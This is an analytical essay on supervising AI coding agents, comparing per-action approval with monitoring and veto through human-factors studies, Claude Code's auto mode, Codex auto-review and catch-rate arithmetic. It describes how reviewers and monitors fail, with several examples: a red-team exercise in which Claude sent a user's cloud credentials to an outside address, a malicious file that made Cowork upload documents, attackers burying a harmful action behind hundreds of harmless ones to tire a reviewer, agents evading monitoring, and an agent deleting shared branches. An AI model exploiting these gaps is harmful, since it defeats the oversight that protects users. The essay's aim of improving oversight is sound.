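Commanders sometimes took a target off the list during the mission and announced this in a chat window with a red message and a sound. A strike on a wrong target meant that a drone hit one of these removed targets because the operator had either fired on it by hand or failed to veto the shot. Operators had nominally two opportunities for this error in the easier session and three in the harder one.

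Drones struck eight wrong targets, seven of them in the harder session. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto operators were complacent, because they let the computer fire without checking each shot against the updated orders. They conclude that a veto may be unsuitable where a mistaken action would have severe consequences.

This explanation does not account for the manual group, which had no automatic firing to rely on but also struck more wrong targets than the two groups in the middle. Those operators may have been too busy reading a table of times to take in the chat message, and the veto operators may have missed it for a similar reason. The veto box showed the upcoming shot but not that the target was no longer on the list, so the operator had to remember that or look it up. An approval request in the same box would have left out the same information.

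The difference between the groups could also easily be due to chance. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment, gives a p-value of 0.878, which means differences at least this large would occur about 88% of the time if all four versions were equally safe. The researchers still single out the veto version in their summary for its greater number of mistaken strikes.

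With three people per group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a real difference. Each group had about 15 opportunities to strike a wrong target. Suppose one group had struck four and another none. Even if the opportunities were independent, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 10% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Each person had several of the opportunities, so the evidence would be weaker still.

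The finding that the veto operators understood current events best is also in some doubt. Cummings and Mitchell say it is based on people's answers to questions in the chat window. In the longer report, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan give the same statistics but say they dropped those answers, which did not agree with an observer's ratings, and used the ratings instead. Whichever account is right, the veto operators had no such advantage in predicting what would happen next, which they need to do to stop a shot before it is fired.

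The veto had clearer benefits for speed. Drones in the veto group spent the least time waiting for the operator. The group also had the best average score in the harder session, though it was significantly better only than the active group. Across all versions, 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention.

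However, automatic firing did not free up the operators' attention. The veto group took as long to answer questions in the chat as the manual group, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan think that people who don't carry out the actions themselves have to work harder to keep track of them. If so, staff who switch from answering prompts to monitoring may not be able to fill the freed time with other work and still monitor well.

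Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a real case in which operators had even less time to veto. During the 2003 war in Iraq, the American Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system would fire unless its crew vetoed the launch, which they had about 15 seconds to do. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. Better information might have helped them use the 15 seconds well. Requiring approval might not have prevented the launches, since people in laboratory tests tend to accept a computer's recommendations even when it is unreliable. But under approval, a crew that was too unsure to act would not have fired.

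### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods studied why a veto is hard to use even for experts who have noticed a problem. They examined proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions. Nobody had built such a system, so they invented incidents and asked four working controllers (with nearly 14 years' experience on average), an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher to solve them under the proposed rules.

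In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after it had said it was starting to climb. A stream of other traffic was about to cross its path. The group considered several responses and found fault with each:

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft | Too much work at once, and perhaps twice the spacing they needed |
| Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance | Too many messages for a busy controller |
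| Take control of only the nearest aircraft | Nobody knows what the ones behind will do |
| Warn everyone about the silent aircraft | Nobody can say where it is going |

The controllers did not agree on any of these. One finally asked whether they had to do anything, and another said the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft anyway.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention determines what kind is possible. Early on, the controller doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so the response has to cover many of them. That slows traffic, adds work and is hard to justify to pilots who can see nothing wrong. A controller who waits for better evidence can tell which aircraft are in danger, but has time to instruct only a few of them, and each needs detailed directions while the situation worsens.

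An alarm would help a controller who had not noticed the problem, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to choose the threshold at which it sounds. If the threshold is low, the alarm sounds before there is good evidence and doesn't account for what the controller knows. If it is high, the controller takes over a problem that is already difficult. In both cases, all the work passes from the machine to the controller when the alarm sounds.

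Experience may not teach people the right moment to intervene either. Dekker and Woods describe how controllers step in sooner after a late intervention barely succeeds. But if they step in early and nothing bad happens, they can't tell whether they prevented an accident or interrupted a safe flight. After enough early interventions, they gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another close call. A person who vetoes an agent's command has the same difficulty, unless they later find out what the command would have done.

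Dekker and Woods propose that the machine should keep reporting how hard it is working to hold things steady, so that a person can investigate before there is an emergency. Olson recounts an accident that shows the value of such reports. After a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, its autopilot kept the wings level by pushing harder and harder on the controls, but the crew could not easily see this. When they switched the autopilot off, they were unprepared for the force needed, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. A coding agent could similarly report that it has tried six ways around the same error. Like the questions an agent asks when it is unsure, such reports would be little help against planted instructions.

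The incident illustrates the dilemma well but is a limited test of it. Six people discussed still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit, and Dekker and Woods did not measure how often controllers intervene too early or too late. The group's failure to find a good answer is more striking because they were under no time pressure. But a single controller in charge would have had to choose, and might have chosen well. The study did not test the argument that no amount of training would solve the problem.

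### How far this applies to AI agents

Most people who use AI agents are less well placed to supervise them than these operators were to supervise their systems. The pilots and controllers were professionals, and even the drone operators, who included students, trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to reach a minimum standard. Supervision was also their main job during the experiment, whereas a programmer often has other work to do while an agent runs.

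Decisions also came fairly slowly. If each of the 19 targets needed one box for arming and another for firing, a veto operator saw 38 boxes in half an hour, or about one every 47 seconds. The simulator ran at roughly four times real speed, so in the field the interval would be about three minutes. All the boxes concerned the same two actions. An AI agent can take many actions in three minutes, and they may have little in common.

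The pilots also had more reason to be suspicious than most users, since every descent contained a conflict. If they still often missed conflicts, users who rarely see a harmful action probably won't do better at catching equally subtle ones.

In one respect, approval should work better for agents than in a cockpit. An aircraft keeps moving while the pilot considers a request, so taking too long can be dangerous. An agent stops and waits for approval, and usually nothing gets worse in the meantime. People with a deadline still feel time pressure, but they can often take another minute, which a pilot on a descent may not be able to do.

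The dilemma about early and late vetoes is also less severe for many agents. A supervisor can often pause an agent, read what it has done and let it continue, whereas an air traffic controller can't pause the traffic while gathering evidence. An early veto then needs little justification, because it delays the work by only a few minutes, or longer if the user has to restart the task. A supervisor who pauses the agent at every doubtful step is in effect approving actions one by one, but only those they notice in time.

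Results on how many drones one person can watch are harder to apply. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. Supervising meant checking readings from systems such as the engine and the communication link. When the display showed all the drones together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, operators spotted a fault in five seconds on average. Only five people took part, and the same five tested each new design, so practice may have helped them. Their task was also much easier than supervising an agent because an engine reading has a normal range, which the manufacturer can write down beforehand. Most of an agent's actions have no such range. For example, sending a file to an outside address may be required for one task but a serious leak in another.

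## Reducing the number of decisions that reach a person

AI agents act far more often than the aircraft and drones in these experiments, so companies have looked for ways to give people fewer decisions. They can confine the agent to a place where it can do little harm, let people settle some questions in advance, combine many actions into one decision, or have another AI model decide. Each of these methods reduces the number of prompts but lets some actions run without a person seeing them.

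### Isolated environments

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. An agent inside one can run commands without asking, because the operating system blocks anything outside those limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside the project, but denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. In the coding task, the agent could run the tests without a prompt, but would still need approval to push the commit.

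The person sets the boundary, including which folders and passwords the agent can access. The boundary protects people even when they would have approved a harmful action. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. One step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a reviewer comparing the action with the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox that blocked the outside address would still have stopped the transfer.

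An agent can do anything the sandbox permits without a person seeing it. It can still ruin the files in its own project, and Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. Someone demonstrated this with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that needed access to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file could get the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

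Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not inspect activity inside its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but by then it is too late to veto an action.

### Standing rules

Standing rules set in advance which kinds of action run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. Any action that matches an "allow" rule runs without a person reviewing it, and some users of Claude Code and other agents write these rules too broadly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

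Rules in everyday language, such as "never delete anything", have a different weakness, because software has to work out which tools delete things. Yan built a classifier to do this and used it to simulate "never" rules. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan's participants worked with categories that Yan had checked by hand, so these errors don't explain why the participants blocked so little overreach. User-written rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but after Yan included the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was small and could be due to chance. The saving should grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

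An instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push", is weaker than a rule because it can disappear when the agent condenses a long session, as Summer Yue's instruction did. Claude Code's automated reviewer treats such an instruction as a reason to block a push, but Anthropic recommends a rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Plans and batches

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can then approve each edit separately or switch to auto mode.

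The person judges the overall approach, and people seem to judge approaches more critically than single commands. But they don't see any difference between the plan and what the agent then does. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's behaviour. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Someone who relies on both could approve a sensible plan, see the tests pass and never notice an extra line that copies passwords.

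With batch approval, the agent finishes a unit of work and the person reviews all of it together, so they can see what the agent did and how the parts fit. This only works if the effects can wait until after the review. An agent can draft 40 emails for a single review, but it can't send them until the person approves them. The batch also has to be short enough to read carefully. At 15 seconds per email, reviewing 40 takes ten minutes, and a busy person may skim the last 30.

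### How Claude Code's auto mode treats an action

An automated reviewer answers the prompts in the person's place. Under Anthropic's current rules, an action in auto mode goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's standing rules and allows, blocks or prompts for an action that matches one. It ignores "allow" rules broad enough to permit any code at all.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, with exceptions such as files that control Claude Code itself.
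3. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer. Anthropic normally shows it the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple reads. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, so that neither can talk the reviewer into a bad decision.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way.
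5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action in the prompt. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

Claude Code has a separate procedure for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, it asks the user for approval and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes, so the user is still protected while away.

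The person sets the rules and answers the few remaining prompts. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. In its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic had described such questions as a good use of people's attention.

The reviewer would probably miss the salary case, because reading files needs no review and the reviewer doesn't see which files the agent has read. It is more likely to catch the dangerous line in the coding task. Unlike a person who sees only the push command, it can also see the earlier edit, and by default it blocks a push of code that would send secrets elsewhere.

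The reviewer also makes mistakes with actions it does see. Anthropic's first version had two stages. A quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreach. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. An attentive user would have an advantage here because they know what they meant.

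An automated reviewer that judges single actions well may not make whole tasks much safer either. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested other automated reviewers on agents that operate a desktop computer. The best one classified 79.9% of single actions correctly. When it supervised an agent through 45 tasks with built-in hazards, such as extra files that the agent might overwrite, the number of tasks completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

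### How auto mode became the default

In March 2026, auto mode was an option for people who would otherwise have turned prompts off. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while business customers on other plans still had to choose it. Later versions made it the default for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose Manual mode, and organisations can turn auto mode off.

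### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex works in a sandbox, and the reviewer judges only actions that need to go beyond it.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Reads, edits inside the project, and actions the user's rules allow | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
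| Whether the reviewer sees the results of earlier actions | Normally no | Yes |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees with a block | The user can approve the action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again |

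OpenAI's reviewer sees earlier results, which give it more context. For instance, the reviewer may be able to tell whether the agent started the job it now wants to cancel. But instructions planted in a web page can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic gave its reviewer less context to avoid this.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of the seven and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

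These counts don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is no defence against an agent that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Flagged sessions from May and June 2026

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, with "serious" meaning at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode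 sessions.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People who switched to auto mode may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is. They may also have given auto mode longer and more ambitious tasks, which could make it look less safe than it is.

Looking only at flagged sessions also makes the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the software flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the software flags all 63. If it also flags 937 harmless sessions under manual approval, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain serious harm. If it flags 2,562 harmless sessions under auto mode, perhaps because blocked actions also trigger flags, the figure is 2.4%. Two equally safe modes could therefore produce Anthropic's percentages.

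Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so it's also unclear how much chance could have affected the result. The gap is consistent with the experiment in which 1,053 testers approved most dangerous commands, but it is weak evidence that auto mode itself made sessions safer. Outside firms have also tested the reviewer with artificial attacks, and it stopped most of them.

### Do fewer prompts lead to better decisions?

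In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not help people judge the ones that remained. Automated screening cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but people did not block more overreach. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but that may be only because the harmless prompts that screening removed were quicker to answer.

A likely explanation is that most of these people were already reading the prompts. Someone who likes the idea of a lounge pass will approve it whether they face 10 decisions or 18. Screening could still help someone who would otherwise get 200 prompts in an afternoon and stop reading them, but the experiment was too short to test this.

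### Proposals for supporting supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should do more to keep supervisors alert and skilled. They list measures drawn largely from research on automation and on how people use computers. Their work is a position paper without experiments, and they ask other researchers to evaluate the ideas.

Experiments on agent supervision have tested versions of a few of the measures Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a clearer display, but it did not make people better at catching errors. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller approval prompts did help people stop more harmful actions. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval and using automated checks to supplement human review. Yan tested a form of each, and neither led people to block more overreach.

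Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output. If a supervisor misses one, the employer could give them a break or more training. Anthropic used planted commands to measure its testers, but didn't examine whether planting them makes people more careful. It might, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and because supervisors would get feedback, which seemed to help the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results in performance evaluations.

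They also suggest that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't sway their judgment. If this takes a minute per prompt, it would take over three hours for 200 prompts but only three minutes for three. It therefore suits plans and rare, important decisions, and becomes practical only after something else has removed most of the prompts. None of these agent experiments tested this method, batch review, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or regular practice without AI.

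### What is left for people

Anthropic advises that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This seems sensible, since such changes are fairly rare and mistakes can do serious damage, but it works only if the reviewer is still able to judge the changes.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt this because, like Bainbridge, they expect people who rarely intervene to get out of practice. At the rate in OpenAI's example, a person would make about one decision for every 3,300 actions, or about one a week if the agent takes 500 actions a day. When a decision reaches the person, the agent may have been working for hours. The decision is also likely to be difficult, because the reviewer has already refused the action and the agent has found no other way.

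Some of their evidence for the loss of skill is only loosely related to supervision. They cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that anyone became worse at spotting a harmful command. The concern is still plausible, but bringing back frequent prompts is unlikely to solve it. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, so answering prompts does not seem to be useful practice. A programmer who regularly writes code without an agent, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, would probably stay better prepared but lose some of the time the agent saves.

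## Catch rates at realistic action rates

An agent at work takes two or three actions a minute. The most direct measurement comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents took 432,510 actions in 2,783 hours of working time, or 155 an hour. These hours exclude the time agents spent waiting for the user's next message, which made up 92% of the time sessions were open.

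The agents often acted faster than this average. About 4% of actions took longer than a minute to run, and these made up 85% of the time spent running tools. Excluding these, the agents took about 300 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The number of actions also varied widely between requests. Half of requests needed two actions or fewer, while one in ten needed at least 30 and one in a hundred at least 113.

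*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 2 million actions from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers. That is about 111 actions per session, close to the 101 in the logs from Zhu and colleagues. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) counted 45.6 actions per session for agents on GitHub's servers, where a session is a single run of the agent and not a whole conversation.

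Most runs are short. The median Claude Code turn lasted 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in data from Baumann and colleagues, where the longest 0.1% of turns lasted 55 minutes or more. But *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research projects in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours without asking for permission. At 155 actions an hour, that would be 1,000 to 1,800 actions per project.

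Most people run one agent at a time. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never did, and nearly 29% had at some point run five or more at once. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) runs three to eight in a grid of terminal windows. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once and found they already struggle to coordinate and monitor them.

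The number of approval prompts in a working day is less certain. Neither Anthropic's "dozens or hundreds" a day nor the hundreds per session mentioned in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is an actual count, but an estimate is possible from the kinds of action agents take. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on game programming, between 35% and 54% of the actions of six recent models only inspected something, and a tool like Claude Code usually allows that without asking. The calculations below use these values:

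| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour of agent work | 155 | Measured in agent logs |
| Share of actions that trigger a prompt in manual mode | Half | Assumed, based on the share that only inspect |
| Hours an agent works per day | 4 | Assumed |
| Time to answer a prompt | 8 to 33 seconds | Measured on people |
| Agents per person | 1 to 8 | Reported by users |

This gives about 310 prompts a day for one agent. Answering them would take 41 minutes at 8 seconds each and almost three hours at 33 seconds.

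### How much attention supervision takes

Suppose one person reviews every action, including reads. If an agent takes roughly 200 actions an hour and each review takes 8 seconds, reviewing one agent's actions takes 27 minutes of each hour. Four agents would require 107 minutes of review per hour, so one person could not keep up.

The measured values change this less than one might expect. The table below combines 155 actions an hour with the 7.9 seconds Yan's participants took per prompt, and with the times Hossain and colleagues measured for their shortest and most effective prompts.

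| Time per review | Review time per hour of work, one agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds | 20 minutes | 82 minutes |
| 16.3 seconds | 42 minutes | 169 minutes |
| 33.2 seconds | 86 minutes | 344 minutes |

If only half the actions trigger a prompt, these times halve, but the most effective prompts would still take 43 minutes for each hour a single agent works.

When agents act faster than a person can review, approval makes them wait, while monitoring lets them continue and the person misses some actions. A person who spends 7.9 seconds on each action can approve at most 456 an hour, about as many as three unsupervised agents would take, so adding a fourth doesn't increase the number of actions completed. Under monitoring, four agents together act about every 6 seconds, so a person who also needs 7.9 seconds per action can follow at most 73% of their actions. With eight agents,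 the limit is 37%. These percentages are upper limits on *w*, the chance that the person is watching when a harmful action happens.

A supervisor can raise these limits by skipping read-only actions, but would then miss the salary case. People with a queue of prompts may also click faster instead of making the agents wait. The work would then continue at full speed, but the overload would lower *a*, the chance that they attend to a prompt.

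### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Asking a person about more actions could make an agent less safe if the person's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan, explores this with a simulation. Turan compiled 125 actions of a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a simulated reviewer.

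After *k* reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a harmful action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *k* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions and then gets two percentage points worse with each one. After 65 actions, the reviewer catches only a fifth of the harmful ones.

Turan then varied the threshold. If it is high, the software lets harmful actions through by itself. If it is low, the reviewer wears out on harmless actions and misses harmful ones that come later. The fewest harmful actions got through somewhere in between:

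| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Harmful actions that got through at that share | Harmful actions that got through when the person reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Two thirds of the actions in the set needed approval or blocking, so the best share, 64%, is about the same as the share of risky actions. In ordinary work, where harmful actions are rare, the best share would presumably be far lower, which would make 64% a poor target.

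In the simulation, an attacker can also exploit reviewer fatigue. With a capacity of 25 and software that sends 88% of routine actions for review, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time. If the software sends only 26%, the attack never works with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but it works 80% of the time with about 250. Sending fewer routine actions for review therefore forces the attacker to add more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

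None of these results come from human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the best share falls below 100% because of how the model assumes fatigue works. The three "reviewers" whose opinions Turan compared were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person. They agreed only moderately, with the pragmatic one calling 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. In a second simulation, from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed fatigue values.

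The closest measurement on people comes from Anthropic's test, in which the catch rate fell from 17% when testers were fresh to 5%. Suppose the rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest, though the real decline is probably more gradual. Someone who reviews all 125 actions then catches 9.8% of the harmful ones, if they are evenly spread. Someone who reviews only 50 catches 17% of the harmful actions in that group, so the group must contain at least 58% of all harmful actions for the shorter review to catch more. A random selection would contain only 40%. On these numbers, cutting prompts helps only if the software is fairly good at choosing which ones to keep.

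### When monitoring catches more than approval

The formulas for the catch rate, *p* × *a* × *r* for approval and *w* × *q* × *s* for monitoring, let us work out how good monitoring has to be. The measured values for approval are 5% and 17% from Anthropic's test and about 60% from Yan's. Candidate values for *q*, the chance that an attentive monitor recognises the harm, come from two studies. Programmers fixed 39% of hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, and people recognised 54% of wrong answers from an agent's ordinary log in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

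Monitoring catches more if *w* × *s*, the chance that the person is watching and stops the action in time, is greater than the approval catch rate divided by *q*.

| Catch rate under approval | Needed chance of watching and stopping in time, if *q* is 39% | If *q* is 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 13% | 9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 35% | 25% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 44% | 31% |
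| 59.6% (Yan, full approval) | Impossible | Impossible |

These values come from very different tasks, so they illustrate the method and don't show which mode is safer.

A fairer comparison would use the same actions in both modes. If a person who looks at an action is equally likely to recognise the harm in either mode, *q* equals *r* and they cancel out. Monitoring then catches more whenever *w* × *s* is greater than *p* × *a*. For example, someone who properly reads one approval prompt in three would catch more by monitoring only if they were watching, and able to react in time, for more than a third of the harmful actions. This comparison doesn't hold for harm visible only across several actions, because one mode may make such harm easier to recognise than the other.

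The 13% in the table is a low threshold, but many users may not watch the agent even that much. A programmer who watches for less than about one minute in eight would catch more harmful actions by answering prompts, even as badly as Anthropic's testers did late in a session. The exception is harm that the programmer can still catch in time at the next look.

### More agents, less reversible actions

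The next table applies these numbers to someone who only watches, using 39% for *q* and the upper limits on *w* from the attention calculation. The percentages are catch rates under monitoring, each followed by the mode that does better against Anthropic's 17% and 5%.

| Agents watched | Every harmful action can be stopped in time | Half can | One in ten can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39%, monitoring | 20%, monitoring | 4%, approval |
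| 4 | 29%, monitoring | 14%, approval until about 50 prompts | 3%, approval |
| 8 | 14%, approval until about 50 prompts | 7%, approval until about 50 prompts | 1%, approval |

Reversibility affects this comparison most. If monitors can stop only one harmful action in ten before it does damage, even a tired person answering approval prompts catches more than someone monitoring a single agent full-time.

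Adding agents reduces how much a monitor can see, but it also brings on approval fatigue sooner. If half the actions trigger a prompt, one agent produces 50 prompts in about 39 minutes of work, and four produce that many in under ten. If fatigue depends on the number of prompts rather than the time spent, approval would keep its advantage in the middle of the table only briefly.

A firm could also choose the mode for each action, since some actions are easier to reverse than others. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. At 155 actions an hour, requiring approval only for those would produce about one prompt an hour for each agent. A person supervising eight agents could spend 33 seconds on every prompt and use less than six minutes of each hour.

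These actions are hard to identify. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old side versions of the code. The agent began deleting branches from the shared repository, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Software would have to check where the branches are to determine whether approval is needed. Claude also made the 0.8% estimate from single actions, without seeing the rest of the session.

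### Longer sessions and rarer harm

Longer sessions favour monitoring. If the catch rate again drops from 17% to 5% partway through, approval catches 11% of harmful actions over a session of 100 prompts and 8% over 200. To match approval, a monitor then needs a 28% chance of watching and stopping the action in time over 100 prompts, and 21% over 200, down from 44%. Monitors also tire, but performance declined much less in Mackworth's clock experiment than among Anthropic's testers, though part of the testers' decline may not be fatigue.

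Half the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had 25 actions or fewer, too few to produce 50 prompts. But the average session had 101 actions, so these short sessions contain at most an eighth of the total. Most actions therefore happen in long sessions, where approval does worst. Fatigue may also carry over from one short session to the next, which these calculations don't include.

The base rate of harmful actions in ordinary work is uncertain. Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of their sessions. If each of those sessions contained one such action, the rate would be about one in 5,800 actions. This excludes mistakes and other kinds of overreach, so harmful actions overall are probably more common.

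Rarer harm can also make people search less carefully. Yan's 60% and the 39% for *q* come from tests in which overreach or faults were common, while Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command. If rarity halved the 39%, a monitor would need an 87% chance of watching and stopping the harm in time to beat an approval catch rate of 17%, or a 26% chance to beat one of 5%. The break-even table therefore favors monitoring, because it uses results from rare harm for approval and from common harm for monitoring.

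### Blocked work and waiting

Both modes also stop a lot of harmless work. If one action in 5,800 is harmful and half of all actions require a prompt, a person answers about 2,900 prompts for each harmful action. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, and at that rate the person would refuse 87. Under monitoring, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, or about 30 interruptions over the same 5,800 actions. Many of these refusals and interruptions are sensible corrections, so neither number is a count of false alarms.

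The time a person spends per harmful action stopped depends heavily on how many agents they supervise. These figures assume that each prompt takes 7.9 seconds and that a monitor can stop every harm they recognise.

| Supervision | Hours of a person's time per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|
| Approval, at a 17% catch rate | 37 |
| Approval, at a 5% catch rate | 127 |
| Watching one agent | 96 |
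| Watching four agents | 33 |

Someone watching four agents misses more harmful actions than someone watching one, but also stops more per hour because there are more to see. The 127-hour figure is probably too high, since people who have stopped reading answer faster than Yan's participants did. In all these cases, supervision is worth the time only if a harmful action would, on average, do more damage than the hours in the table are worth.

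Approval also makes the agent wait. If someone answers each prompt in 8 seconds, an hour of agent work takes about ten minutes longer. The delay is much greater if they are busy elsewhere. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, developers took a median of 1.4 minutes to send their next message, and more than 20 minutes in a tenth of cases. If each prompt took 1.4 minutes to answer, an hour of work would take almost three hours. This probably overstates the delay, because people need longer to read a finished result and write a new request than to answer a prompt.

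Waits for approval are longest when no supervisor is present. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and found that four wait for approval without a time limit. An agent that asks for permission at seven in the evening may do nothing until nine the next morning. A monitored agent could take more than 2,000 actions in those 14 hours, but the supervisor could undo only the harm that was still reversible at nine.

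## How to test which mode catches more harmful actions

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to supervise the same AI agent through either per-action approval or live monitoring with a veto. Everyone in Yan's study supervised the same 18 actions, but no group could stop an action that was already running.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategy affected how often people faced problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected the ones they saw. Plan-based strategies, for example, were associated with fewer problematic actions but not with an equally large improvement in stopping them. If each mode produces its own harmful actions, a low total may reflect what the agent did rather than how well the person supervised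 it.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks under five levels of human authority. In one example, an airline agent working alone rebooked a passenger in the wrong cabin, while an agent working with a person got it right. But the benchmark is designed to test AI models, and it groups approval and veto into a single category called "control", so it can't show which of the two works better.

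### The same harmful actions in every group

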